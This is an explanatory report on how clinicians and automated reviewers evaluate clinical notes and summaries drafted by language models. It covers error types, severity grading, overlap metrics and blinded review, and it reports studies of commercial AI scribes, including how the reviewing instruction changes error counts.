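# Evaluating clinical text written by language models: factual errors, domain specificity and clinician preference in blinded reviews

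## Clinical text written by language models, and what evaluators try to measure

Clinical text is writing that enters a patient's record or informs care, such as a visit note, a discharge summary, the conclusion of a radiology report or a reply to a clinical question. Large language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text to write in response to requests, now draft all of these. A clinician normally reads and corrects the draft and takes responsibility for it.

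Firms that make these tools and hospitals that buy them often ask a small panel of clinicians to rate the texts without knowing who or what wrote each one. The panel may look for factual errors, which are statements that the source (the transcript, record or findings the model worked from) or established medical knowledge contradicts or does not support, and needed facts that the draft leaves out. It may judge domain specificity, which is how far a text has the content, precision and conventions that a given specialty needs. Clinicians may also state a preference by saying which of two texts they would choose for a particular use. A draft can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

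Many doctors already use AI to write clinical text. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 72% of US physicians used AI for at least one task in their practice early in the year. About 30% used it for discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, 28% for visit notes, charts or billing codes, and 19% to draft replies to patients. By November, more than half of US physicians said they used AI daily, according to a survey by Doximity, an online network for doctors that also offers AI tools, reported in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026). In Britain, Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues (2026) surveyed 598 general practitioners (GPs) for *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care* and found that 40% used software that writes up consultations, on average in 60% of their appointments.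 *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, a survey of 1,003 GPs in August 2025, found that only 14% did. Both were online surveys of doctors who chose to answer, so the difference between them is a poor measure of growth.

There is less evidence on whether the notes are accurate. *Evaluation of Ambient Voice Technology in the National Health Service in England* (Morris, Shand and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to study the software in four hospital and mental health trusts. The study will measure documentation time, costs and staff experience, but it excludes the clinical accuracy of the notes. The research for *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), published by Healthwatch, England's patient watchdog, began after people told their local branch that the software was causing errors in medical records.

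### The kinds of text

| Text | Source | Main readers |
|---|---|---|
| Ambient scribe note | Recording or transcript of the consultation | The clinician who signs it, whoever sees the patient next, sometimes the patient |
| Discharge or emergency summary | Notes, test results and drug charts from the stay | The patient's GP or the next care team |
| Radiology impression | The findings in the same report, sometimes earlier reports or the images | The doctor who ordered the scan |
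| Reply to a patient's message | The message and the patient's record | The patient |
| Answer to a clinician's question | Published research and guidelines, plus whatever the question contains | The clinician who asked |

An ambient scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. The GPs surveyed by Derksen and colleagues named 34 different products. Most of the current users who described their use mentioned notes, but 28% also mentioned letters, referrals or messages to patients. Another 9% used the scribe for help with diagnosis or management, which goes beyond its intended purpose. Under NHS England's *Using AI enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, staff must check the scribe's text before adding it to the record.

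A two-week hospital stay can produce hundreds of record entries, but the GP wants a one-page discharge summary covering why the patient came in, what changed, which drugs to stop and what to follow up. The summary has to omit most of the record, so a reviewer cannot treat every missing fact as a fault. An emergency summary does the same job for a visit of a few hours, often while some results are still outstanding.

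A radiology report describes what the radiologist saw and then ends with an impression, a few lines on what the findings mean for the patient. A model that drafts the impression has to rank the findings. A new lung nodule belongs at the top even if the report describes an old rib fracture at greater length.

Patients often cannot tell when a reply contains a medical error, so the clinician who sends it is the last check. Clinicians may not be much better at spotting errors in a model's answers to their own questions. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes research on OpenEvidence, a service that answers clinical questions. Its monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. About half of the queries concerned clinical decisions, and users often asked about areas outside their own specialty.

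### One consultation, two drafts

An invented case shows how the measures can give different results for the same text. Mr Hale, aged 67, attends a heart failure clinic. Over the past fortnight he has become more breathless on the stairs, started sleeping on three pillows and gained 3 kg. He mentions that penicillin once made his face swell and his throat close. The cardiologist notes that his last heart scan showed an ejection fraction (the share of blood that the main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat) of 35%. She finds raised pressure in his neck veins and swelling up to the middle of his shins. She doubles his furosemide, a drug that makes the body shed fluid, from 40 mg to 80 mg once a day, and orders a kidney blood test in a week.

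Two systems draft a note from the recording. Draft A reads:

> Mr Hale came to clinic today for a review of his heart condition. He has felt more short of breath recently and has some swelling in his legs. He is allergic to penicillin. On examination he had signs of extra fluid. We increased his furosemide to 40 mg once a day and will repeat his blood tests soon.

Draft B reads:

> HFrEF, EF 35%. 2/52 worsening SOB on stairs, 3-pillow orthopnoea, wt +3 kg. JVP raised, oedema to mid-shin. Furosemide 40 → 80 mg OD. U&E 1/52.

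Draft A is fluent but gives the wrong dose, and it is general enough to fit almost any heart patient. Draft B uses a cardiologist's shorthand and gives the right dose, but it leaves out the allergy.

The ranking on factual errors depends on what reviewers count as an error. If they count only statements that contradict the source, A has one error and B has none. If they also count omissions, each draft has one serious fault, and a strict reviewer might also fault A for leaving out the weight gain and the pillows. Weighing the faults by severity does not settle the ranking either. A's error would keep Mr Hale on his old dose of 40 mg, and he may end up in hospital with fluid on his lungs, though he or his pharmacist could notice that the "increase" changed nothing. B's omission of the allergy does no harm unless somebody relies on the note and treats a chest infection with penicillin, which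 could kill him.

Domain specificity is easier to judge. B is more specific because it includes the ejection fraction, the weight and the exact timing of the blood test, which a heart failure specialist needs and A omits.

Preference depends on who is choosing and for what purpose. The cardiologist who sees Mr Hale again would probably choose B, since she can read it in ten seconds. Mr Hale would want A, and so might his GP. But if the panel sees only the two notes and not the transcript, it can't detect either fault, because furosemide 40 mg once a day is an ordinary dose and nothing in the note shows that an allergy was left out. The panel may well pick the draft that reads better.

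### Faithful to the source, true about medicine

"Factually correct" can mean faithful, which is when the source supports a statement, or medically true, which is when the statement agrees with established knowledge. A text can be faithful without being medically true, and vice versa.

Suppose draft A had ended with "We advised him to weigh himself every morning." That is standard advice in heart failure, and a cardiologist who read only the note would approve of it, but nobody gave Mr Hale that advice. Evaluators call such a statement a hallucination, which means content that the source does not support, whether or not it is true. This one matters because the next nurse will assume that he knows to watch his weight. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026), a news report on a Healthwatch warning, gives a real example. One scribe recorded a doctor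 telling a patient to continue Prozac, an antidepressant, which that doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. A reviewer would need the recording to catch that error, because medical knowledge alone would not reveal it.

Suppose Mr Hale had said that he takes furosemide to thin his blood, and the draft recorded "takes furosemide as a blood thinner". The transcript supports this statement, but it is false, and a surgeon who believed it might delay an operation. The same thing happens on a larger scale with discharge summaries, where a model can faithfully repeat a wrong diagnosis that somebody entered in the record years ago.

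The two tests require different materials and partly different people. To check faithfulness, a reviewer must patiently compare the text with its source. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes tools that break a summary into single statements and compare each with the source, which other language models can partly do. Checking medical truth requires expertise and sometimes a guideline.

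Which test matters more depends on the kind of text. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) sorts medical uses by how much the model is allowed to do. It emphasises factual grounding for tools that explain, extract or summarise, and sound reasoning, coverage and appropriate confidence for tools that recommend. On that view, a scribe note should be checked mainly against the transcript. An answer about which antibiotic to use has no transcript, so a reviewer has to judge whether the advice is medically sound. A reply to a patient needs both checks because it draws on the record and also gives advice.

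### Why exam scores and word overlap fall short

Developers have long reported scores on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Ye and colleagues recommend such tests as a low-cost way to find gaps in a model's knowledge. But an exam question supplies the facts of a case and asks for one option from a short list, so it doesn't test whether a model would misreport a recording or leave out an allergy. A model could pick the right drug for heart failure every time and still write down a dose of 40 when the doctor said 80. McKinney and colleagues say these benchmarks measure recall of facts more than usefulness in practice. Newer benchmarks are closer to clinical work. MedHELM, for example, covers 121 clinical tasks, including writing notes, though an overall score can hide a poor result on any single task.

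The best-known overlap scores, BLEU and ROUGE, compare a draft with a reference text, usually one that a person wrote, and count the words and short runs of words that the two share. BLEU starts from the share of the draft's word runs that also occur in the reference, while ROUGE, in its common form, starts from the share of the reference's word runs that also occur in the draft.

Word-overlap scores favour copied wording and may fall only slightly when a digit is wrong, so a draft with the wrong dose can outscore a correct paraphrase. If the reference is "Increase furosemide to 80 mg once daily", the draft "Increase furosemide to 40 mg once daily" contains six of its seven words (86%). The draft "Double the water tablet from 40 to 80 mg each morning" gives the right instruction but contains only three (43%). The draft with the wrong dose also matches more pairs of neighbouring words, four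 out of six compared with two.

A single lost word can lower an overlap score even less in a long document. Stanciuc reports that a patient in England read in a scribe's text that they had demyelination, the nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis. The test result had read "null demyelination", but the scribe had dropped "null". In a 200-word letter, that omission would leave 199 reference words in place, an overlap of 99.5%.

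Later scores such as BERTScore turn words into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and compare those instead, so they give proper credit to the water tablet. According to McKinney and colleagues, however, they can remain insensitive to negations, numbers and names, where the dangerous errors in clinical text tend to occur. Ye and colleagues report that both kinds of score correlate only weakly with factuality. A high score also means only that the draft resembles one clinician's reference note, which may itself omit the allergy.

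### What blinding is for

Evaluators turned to people who can read a note as its users would. McKinney and colleagues call human review within a clinical workflow the gold standard, but note that it is hard to do at scale and that reviewers may disagree. Structured scoring forms with defined criteria help because they let evaluators measure how often raters agree and compare studies.

Clinicians' opinions about AI can also affect their ratings. A doctor who distrusts it may comb through a draft she knows came from software but read a colleague's note charitably. A doctor who helped choose the product may favor its drafts. Blinding hides the author's identity so that raters apply the same habits to every text. Blinding only works with texts from more than one source, such as clinicians or a second system, because hiding the label has no effect if raters know that every text came from the same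 product.

Surveys of users are not blinded. In *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, 55% of the 141 scribe users rated the output better than standard notes, while 32% said errors occurred often or always. These users knew which notes the software had drafted and had kept using it. Their approval may be deserved, but it may also reflect relief at not having to type the notes, and the survey cannot separate the two.

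Blinding does not affect whether a rater can find an error. A panel that does not know who wrote Mr Hale's two notes still needs the transcript to see that the dose is wrong. Blinding can also fail, because a rater who has seen a few hundred scribe notes will probably guess from the style where draft A came from.

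## Deciding what counts as a factual error

Two reviewers with the same transcript can disagree about how many errors draft A contains because they use different rules for what counts. One counts only the wrong furosemide dose. Another also counts the omitted weight gain and pillows, and the word "soon", because the cardiologist said a week. A study has to set its rules before reviewers start counting.

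### Four kinds of error

*Development of a Preliminary Patient Safety Classification System for Generative AI* (Hose et al., 2025) sorts the errors of medical chatbots and ambient scribes into categories. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley et al., 2025) defines the four categories that apply to a scribe's note and gives a real example of each.

| Kind | Definition | Example from a scribe's note | Example for Mr Hale |
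|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | The note leaves out key information | The ear examination does not say which ear | No mention of the penicillin allergy |
| Addition | The note contains inappropriate or irrelevant extra information | A drug "to help with flare-ups", though the patient had described no recent ones | "We advised him to weigh himself every morning" |
| Wrong output | The note contains an incorrect statement | The note links the contrast dye to the wrong test | Furosemide 40 mg instead of 80 mg |
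| Irrelevant or misplaced text | The statement is correct but does not suit the clinical context | The note dwells on steroid injections that had no bearing on the visit | The allergy appears under "Social history" |

Biro and colleagues tested two commercial scribes. A researcher playing the patient and a doctor in training read out scripts from 11 real consultations, and the doctors then checked the 44 draft notes. The products made similar numbers of errors, 66 for product A and 61 for product B, but the types of error differed. Omissions made up 83% of A's errors and 54% of B's, while a quarter of B's errors were irrelevant or misplaced text. Omissions are harder to notice than irrelevant or misplaced text because the checker has to remember what the patient said. Hose and colleagues also report 66 scribe errors over 11 visits, 83% of them omissions. The two papers probably describe the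 same errors, so they should not count as separate findings.

The mix of error types changes with the task. In *Exploring Ambient Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Learning and Feedback* (2026), which simulated handovers from the operating theatre to intensive care, five notes contained 18 errors, and wrong output was the most frequent type. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (2026), software recorded medication histories from video and audio. It made 46 errors, of which 36 were incorrect content and ten were omissions.

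One of those 46 errors shows how the categories overlap. The scribe recorded a patient's prawn allergy as "nil known". A reviewer could call this an omission because the allergy is missing, an addition because nobody said "nil known", or wrong output, and a careless tally would count it three times. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) classes an error as an inaccuracy if the correct value is somewhere in the source and as a hallucination if it is not. Under this rule, the prawn allergy error counts as one inaccuracy. This definition of "hallucination" is narrower than the usual one, so the paper's hallucination rate is not directly comparable with one that uses the broader definition.

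Omissions cause the most disagreement because someone has to decide which facts a text needs. Williams and colleagues let each reviewer decide, and the reviewers agreed less often about omissions than about inaccuracies or hallucinations. A safer method is to list the needed facts from the transcript before anyone opens a draft, so that all reviewers apply the same list even if some disagree with it. For Mr Hale's clinic note, a cardiologist might list the allergy, the ejection fraction, the weight gain, the three pillows, the new dose and the blood test in a week. Draft A then has three omissions and draft B has one.

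### Findings, inferences and inventions

Clinicians record inferences as well as what they hear. A cardiologist who sees swollen legs and raised neck veins writes "fluid overload", and nobody calls that an error. Reviewers who accept only what the transcript states word for word would flag it, along with much of normal medical writing. But if they accepted anything plausible, they would miss the most dangerous fabrications, since a good model's fabrications are usually plausible.

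Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, draw a workable distinction between documented findings, clinically defensible inferences and general medical knowledge. An inference that goes beyond the stated facts is acceptable if a clinician could defend it and the wording shows how sure the writer is. A finding about the patient that the source does not document is an unsupported claim, however plausible. The rubric was meant for answers in which a model reasons about a case, but the distinctions also apply to notes. Nobody has yet tested whether raters apply the rubric consistently.

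Suppose four more sentences turn up in a draft about Mr Hale:

- "The veins in his neck were raised." The cardiologist said so, which makes this a documented finding.
- "He is probably retaining fluid because his heart failure has worsened." Nobody said this aloud, but it follows from the weight, the veins and the swelling, and "probably" is honest. This is a defensible inference.
- "There were crackles at both lung bases." Many patients in his state have them, but the transcript does not show that anyone listened to his chest. This is an invention.
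- "Furosemide can lower potassium." This is general knowledge, and the reviewer checks it against medicine and not against the transcript.

A practical test is whether a clinician could infer the statement from the source, or whether someone would have had to look, ask or measure. Reporting crackles, for example, requires someone to have listened to the patient's chest with a stethoscope. Reporting "no chest pain" requires someone to have asked the patient. If nobody asked, the statement is invented, even if the patient has no chest pain. A doctor who reads it later will assume that a colleague checked.

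Sometimes a factual error comes from the heading a statement is placed under. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, and two of the products wrote up physical examinations for telephone calls. In one call, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not. The note still described the patient's rash in an examination section. A rash that a patient describes is a symptom, but the next reader would take the same description under "Examination" to mean that a clinician saw it.

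Some studies use a stricter rule. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025), a study of discharge instructions, accepts only content that the reference text entails, meaning content that must be true if the reference is. "We doubled his furosemide" passes, since 80 is twice 40. The sentence about worsening heart failure fails, because fluid can build up for other reasons. Both rules are reasonable, but they give different error counts. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study in which counting reasonable inferences as supported changed the share of flagged notes by a factor of nearly four. How strictly reviewers are told to judge can have an even larger effect.

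Text for patients needs an exception, because a letter that tells Mr Hale what furosemide does has to include things the cardiologist never said to him. *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients* (2026), on explaining cancer specialists' recommendations to patients, argues that treating every addition as an error would penalise the explanations these readers need. The exception should cover only general explanations, such as "This tablet makes you pass more water", and reviewers should still check that they are true. "You told us you have been skipping tablets" is a claim about Mr Hale, so it needs support from the transcript.

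### Sentences, claims or whole notes

Published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (2026), a reporting checklist for such studies. Some of that variation arises because studies count errors in different units. If one sentence in a five-sentence note is wrong, the error rate is 20% by sentence and 100% by note.

An error rate by claim, where a claim is a single statement that a reviewer can check, depends on how finely the evaluators split the text. If "increased his furosemide to 40 mg once a day" is one claim, draft A has seven claims and a rate of 14%. If the increase, the dose and the frequency are separate claims, it has nine and the rate is 11%. In *FactEHR*, Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2024) had four language models split 2,168 clinical notes into single facts, and some models produced 2.6 times as many facts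 per sentence as others. A product's error rate could therefore fall by half because the evaluators changed the software that splits the text, so anyone who reports a rate by claim should also publish the claims.

Measuring errors per sentence rewards padding. If a scribe adds ten harmless sentences to every note, its error rate per sentence drops, but the clinician has just as many errors to find.

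In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) ran 18 experiments, varying the instructions to the model and the steps it followed. Each experiment used 25 consultations, mostly mock GP appointments, which gave 450 notes in total. Two doctors from a group of 50 reviewed each note. They checked whether the transcript supported each sentence of the note, and whether the note included the information from each clinically relevant sentence of the transcript. They found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) and omissions in 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%).

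A clinician who signs notes wants to know how many of them contain an error. If p is the chance that a sentence contains a hallucination, the chance that it does not is 1 − p. If a note has k sentences and each is an independent draw, the chance that all of them are clean is (1 − p)^k, so:

> share of notes with at least one hallucination = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In this study, k is 12,999 sentences divided by 450 notes, or about 29 sentences per note. With a per-sentence error rate p of 0.0147, the formula gives 1 − 0.9853^29, so about 35% of notes would contain at least one error.

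That figure is approximate because the formula assumes that errors occur independently, and they often cluster. One experiment, in which the model had to extract a list of facts before writing the note, produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations in 25 notes. If those notes were of average length, the formula gives an estimate of about 89% of them containing a hallucination, compared with about 28% of the rest, and the overall estimate drops from 35% to 31%. Errors can also cluster in particular notes, perhaps because the conversation was long or muddled. In the audit by Biro and colleagues, 13 of the 44 notes had no errors, but only two or three would have been expected to have none if the 127 errors had been scattered at random.

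Clustering usually makes the formula overstate the share of affected notes, but the sentence rate alone isn't enough to tell by how much. With notes of average length, 191 hallucinated sentences could fit into seven notes or be spread over 191, so anywhere from 2% to 42% of notes could be affected. Evaluators who have already marked every sentence can count the affected notes, and they should report that number.

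The hallucination and omission rates that Asgari and colleagues report are also easy to misread side by side, because the first is a share of note sentences and the second a share of the far more numerous transcript sentences. The percentages suggest two omissions for every hallucination, but each note had on average 3.8 omitted sentences and 0.4 hallucinated ones, a ratio of nine to one. Asgari and colleagues stress that hallucinations were more often major, meaning that they could change the patient's diagnosis or management if nobody corrected them (44%, compared with 17% of omissions). But omissions were so much more common that 286 of them were major, compared with 84 hallucinations. The gap may be somewhat smaller in practice, since a patient can mention one fact in several sentences, and a note that leaves it out is then counted as omitting them all.

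Neither rate applies to a product that a hospital could buy. The pooled figures combine results from good and bad instructions, including an experiment with clinician-written notes and another that started from deliberately faulty notes. Of the two best experiments, each with 25 notes, one found one major hallucination and ten major omissions, and the other found two major hallucinations and no major omissions. All of the model-written notes came from a 2023 version of GPT-4 that OpenAI has since replaced.

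All of the authors worked for Tortus AI, a company that sells an ambient scribe. The doctors who marked the notes were paid volunteers, but the company's senior clinicians settled their disagreements and two of the authors scored the safety impact. People with a stake in a low error count therefore made the final decisions on borderline cases. The definitions and method are still useful, and an independent team could repeat the work because the consultations are public and the authors published their prompts.

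A count of errors needs a rule about duplicates. Fox and colleagues searched the same notes 12 times for different kinds of fault, which produced 618 verified findings. When they grouped the findings that a single correction would fix, about 265 distinct errors remained. A different way of grouping left between 352 and 529. Duplicates cannot inflate their main result, which is that 31.3% of notes had at least one verified failure.

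### How much harm an error could do

Counting errors gives a misspelled street name the same weight as a missing allergy, so most studies also grade severity. Asgari and colleagues adapted a method used to assess the safety of medical devices, in which an assessor rates likelihood and consequence separately, then combines them in a grid.

Consequence has five levels: "minor", "significant", "considerable", "major" and "catastrophic". "Minor" covers slight injury or upset to one patient, who recovers quickly. "Major" includes the death of one patient, and "catastrophic" requires several patients to die or suffer permanent harm. The dose error in draft A is probably "considerable", because Mr Hale might need a hospital bed but should recover, while the missing allergy in draft B is "major".

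Likelihood runs from "very low", when the error appears in fewer than 1% of texts, to "very high", when it appears in more than 90%. This measures how often the error occurs, not how often it harms a patient. A scribe might omit a penicillin allergy from one note in ten, but only a few of those patients would ever be offered penicillin because of the note. Likelihood is also hard to rate from a small sample. In a batch of 25 notes, a single error is 4%, so only a batch without the error can be rated "very low". Yet an error that affects one note in ten has about a 7% chance of not appearing in 25 notes.

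Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI*, add a third scale, detectability, to occurrence and severity. Their method comes from engineering, where teams list in advance the ways a system can fail. Eight experts defined 14 kinds of failure for clinical summaries, and reviewers tried the scales on 36 discharge summaries written by a model. The reviewers agreed more in the second round than in the first. The missing allergy in draft B is again worse than the wrong dose in draft A on the third scale, because a pharmacist might catch the wrong dose.

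The study by Williams and colleagues shows what severity grades add to a count of errors, and how averaging can make those grades less useful. They randomly selected 100 visits to the emergency department of the University of California, San Francisco, by adults who went home afterwards. GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5-turbo each summarized the emergency doctor's note from every visit. Two doctors in training checked each summary against the note, and a senior doctor settled the disagreements they could not resolve.

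| | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|
| No error of any kind | 33% | 10% |
| At least one inaccuracy | 10% | 36% |
| At least one hallucination | 42% | 64% |
| At least one omission | 47% | 50% |

Both models date from 2023 and OpenAI has since replaced them, so these rates say little about what a hospital would buy today.

The result depends partly on how errors are defined. The hospital had removed identifying details from the notes, and 15 of GPT-4's hallucinations filled in the blanks. Others were sensible follow-up advice not in the original note, such as when to come back. When the researchers excluded these two groups, the share of error-free summaries rose from 33% to 47%. Excluding the filled-in blanks is reasonable because a working hospital record would not have such blanks. But real records have gaps of other kinds, and GPT-4 filled these in although its instructions told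 it to add nothing. The follow-up advice should still count as an error, for the same reason as the invented advice to Mr Hale about weighing himself.

A senior emergency physician then graded how much harm each of GPT-4's errors could do, from 0 (none) to 7 (death). The mean was 0.57, but three errors scored 4 or more, the range for potential permanent harm. One summary gave the diagnosis as vertigo, probably from a stroke, when the patient had a migraine (6). Another left out that staff had activated the emergency stroke protocol (4), and a third left out the measured pressure inside the patient's eye (4).

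Those three errors have little effect on the mean. The researchers list 122 errors in GPT-4's summaries, so the scores add up to about 70 points, of which the three contribute 14. If all three had scored 0, the mean would have fallen only from 0.57 to 0.46. A model can also improve its mean by making more harmless errors. If GPT-4 had made another 122 trivial errors that scored 0, the mean would have halved, but the same patients would have been at risk.

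Averaging also treats the grades as amounts, although they only rank errors by severity. On this scale, one potential death counts as much as seven cases of potential inconvenience, and few patients would consider those equal. A report should give the number of errors at each grade and describe every serious one in a sentence, as Williams and colleagues did for their three serious errors.

Jiang and colleagues go further and keep the worst errors out of the average. Before anyone sees a model's answer, the case writers list the errors that would be critical for that patient. If one occurs, the reviewer raises a flag that good marks elsewhere cannot cancel. For Mr Hale, the list might include omitting his penicillin allergy and giving the wrong dose for any drug that changed at the visit.

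### A coding sheet

A small panel can use the sheet below to apply these choices. Before the review, a clinician reads the source and lists the facts that the text needs and the errors that would be critical. Reviewers then fill in one column for each error. They do not code documented findings or defensible, suitably worded inferences as errors. They code a wrong value once, as wrong output, and do not also code the right value as an omission.

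| Field | Draft A, error 1 | Draft B, error 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the text | "increased his furosemide to 40 mg once a day" | None |
| Evidence in the source | Cardiologist raises the dose from 40 mg to 80 mg | Penicillin made his face swell and his throat close |
| Kind (omission, addition, wrong output, irrelevant or misplaced) | Wrong output | Omission |
| If an addition: invented finding, indefensible inference or false general statement | Not applicable | Not applicable |
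| Worst plausible consequence if nobody corrects it | Considerable: hospital stay, likely recovery | Major: death of one patient |
| Could a later reader notice it without the source? | Possibly, from last month's prescription | No |
| On the critical list? | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer's certainty (sure, unsure, cannot tell) | Sure | Sure |

Reviewers should choose "cannot tell" rather than "no error" when the recording is unclear or the source is incomplete. The study should report how many of these cases there were.

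After recording the last error, the reviewer fills in four summary fields for the whole text: whether it has any error, how many distinct errors it has, the worst consequence among them and whether any was on the critical list. The reviewer also fills these in for texts without errors, so that the share of texts with errors can be calculated.

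## How the reviewing standard changes the error count

Two teams could use the same coding sheet on the same notes and still report very different error rates, because reviewers have to decide whether something is an error before they record its type. For example, draft A uses the vague "soon" for the blood test. A reviewer who accepts any defensible wording would pass this as a paraphrase, while one who asks whether the cardiologist would want the line corrected would count it as an error. The review standard is the instruction that settles such cases, and Fox and colleagues measured how much it can change an error rate.

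### A count of errors in three commercial scribes

None of the 142 consultations involved a real patient. British clinicians saw actors in 57, and another 45 were simulated American clinic visits. The team wrote the other 40 as scripts and planted details of a kind scribes mishandle in most of them. Three scribe products, which the paper calls A, B and C, wrote 565 notes. Scribe A wrote two per consultation because the team ran it with two templates.

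Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic, searched every note 12 times, 11 times for one particular kind of fault each and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to review. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then each judged these candidates against the full note and transcript, with instructions to reject a candidate if they could reasonably defend the note. A third model, GPT-5.4, settled the 812 candidates on which they disagreed. About one in ten of the reviewed candidates survived, leaving 618 findings in 177 notes, and the rate of 31.3% is based on these.

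The largest group of upheld findings (111) concerned allergies and medication. One note listed nifedipine, a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned, instead of the ibuprofen that the patient took for period pain. Another listed cetirizine, an antihistamine, instead of Cetraben, a skin moisturiser. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, but the note recorded an allergy to aspirin. A doctor who believed the note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

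Another 93 findings were invented identities. When the recording did not establish a patient's name or sex, the scribes often made one up. They called one patient "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug, and described another, who had given his name as John Smith, as "a 32-year-old woman".

Examinations written up for telephone calls account for 42 findings, or about 13 distinct errors, from ten consultations. Fox and colleagues could not calculate a rate because they had no reliable record of which other consultations were remote. Scribe A never made this mistake, but another group of 53 findings, in which the note left out a diagnosis the doctor had told the patient, came only from Scribe A. This happened with both of its templates, so the cause may be the product's note format.

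One error did not fit any of the published categories. A clinician proposed a thumb splint, then immediately chose a wrist brace instead, but two products recorded the thumb splint as applied. A reviewer who searched the transcript for "thumb" and "splint" would have found apparent support for the incorrect record.

The 31.3% figure is specific to this set of notes. None of the products had access to a patient record, and a scribe linked to one would usually know the patient's name and sex. When Fox and colleagues excluded the invented identities and a group of invented dates, the share of notes with an error fell to 24.8%. The overall figure also depends on the mix of consultations, since the share was 43.4% for the British consultations with actors and 13.5% for ten scripts whose author did not know about the planted details. Scribe A had the lowest rate (21.3%, against 40.4% for B and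 42.3% for C) and supplied half the notes, so counting the three products equally would raise the overall figure to 34.7%.

### The same candidates under two instructions

To measure the effect of the review standard, Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 judge again all 1,295 candidate errors from 115 of the notes, this time under a lenient instruction. The model, its settings, the note and the transcript stayed the same. A software check stopped the run if the two prompts differed in anything except the instruction and the closing question.

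Under the strict instruction, the model had to reject a candidate error if it could explain it as a paraphrase, a normal convention, a justified inference or clinically unimportant. The instruction ended with "Default to REFUTED if you are uncertain." Under the lenient instruction, the model had to review the note as a colleague would before it was signed: "would you flag this back to the person who wrote it?" Minor and arguable faults also counted as errors under this instruction.

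| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with at least one upheld error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models and the tiebreaker, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing only the instruction raised the share of notes with an error from about a quarter to nearly all, and the average number of errors per note from one to nine. The model changed 902 candidate errors from rejected to upheld and none from upheld to rejected, so the lenient count includes every error in the strict count.

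The choice of reviewer also affected the count, with GPT-5.5 flagging twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5 under the same strict instruction. Adding the second model and a tiebreaker to Claude Opus 5 changed the share of upheld candidates by only one percentage point, which suggests that a more elaborate review process does little to offset a strict instruction.

A stricter standard reduces the count of some kinds of error more than others. In the full set of 5,898 candidates, the reviewing models upheld 32.2% of the wrong doses and measurements but only 6.1% of the omissions. A dose can be checked against the transcript, but it is usually arguable whether a note needed a missing fact, so reviewers who must reject anything arguable will reject most omissions. The standard made the most difference for text under the wrong heading, where the strict review of the sample upheld 4.3% of candidates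 and the lenient review upheld 88.5%.

The instruction also affected the comparison between products. The share of upheld candidates was 4.5 times as high for the worst product as for the best under the strict review, but only 1.2 times as high under the lenient one. The worst product was C under the strict review and B under the lenient one, so a hospital choosing between them could have favored either, depending on which review it relied on.

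### Which count clinicians support

Two clinicians checked samples of the results without knowing which candidates the models had upheld. The first, a doctor who co-wrote the paper, accepted 20 of 21 upheld findings and all nine sampled candidates that the models had rated important but rejected. The second, who had no other part in the study, judged a different set of items and accepted all 12 upheld findings and all four rejected candidates.

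These checks suggest that few of the 618 findings are false alarms and that the strict count is too low by a clinician's standard. The models rejected 1,697 candidates that they had rated important, and upheld 317. If half of the rejected ones were real, there would be about 1,170 important findings. But the two clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 items, and nobody had planted false errors among them, so they may have tended to accept anything presented as an error.

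A third check gave the opposite result. The doctor who had accepted all nine rejected candidates also looked at ten rejected omissions, and did not think the study should have counted any of them (two were impossible to judge). These omissions were different items, and for most of them the doctor saw only part of the note. The question had also changed since the first check, from whether the candidate was a genuine failure to whether the study should have counted the omission. Clinicians may be as sensitive to the wording of a question as the models were.

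More clinicians would not necessarily settle the matter. Fox and colleagues cite a preprint by Bergman and colleagues (2026) in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors were genuine. Their agreement was 0.24 on Gwet's AC1, a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. In a second preprint, by Bergman and other employees of a scribe vendor, an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of a set of AI notes, while unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of the same set. The clinicians may have missed errors or thought them too small to count, and the percentages do not show which.

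Staff at Composo, which builds tools for evaluating AI systems, ran the three-scribe study. They have no scribe to promote, but the company benefits if buyers conclude that error rates need careful evaluation. They used none of Composo's commercial products in the study and published their prompts, model versions and verdicts. They did not name the scribes or release the notes, so other teams can repeat the method on new notes but cannot check the figures for each product. They ran the review only once, so nobody knows how much the count would vary on a second run.

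### Why audits disagree about omissions

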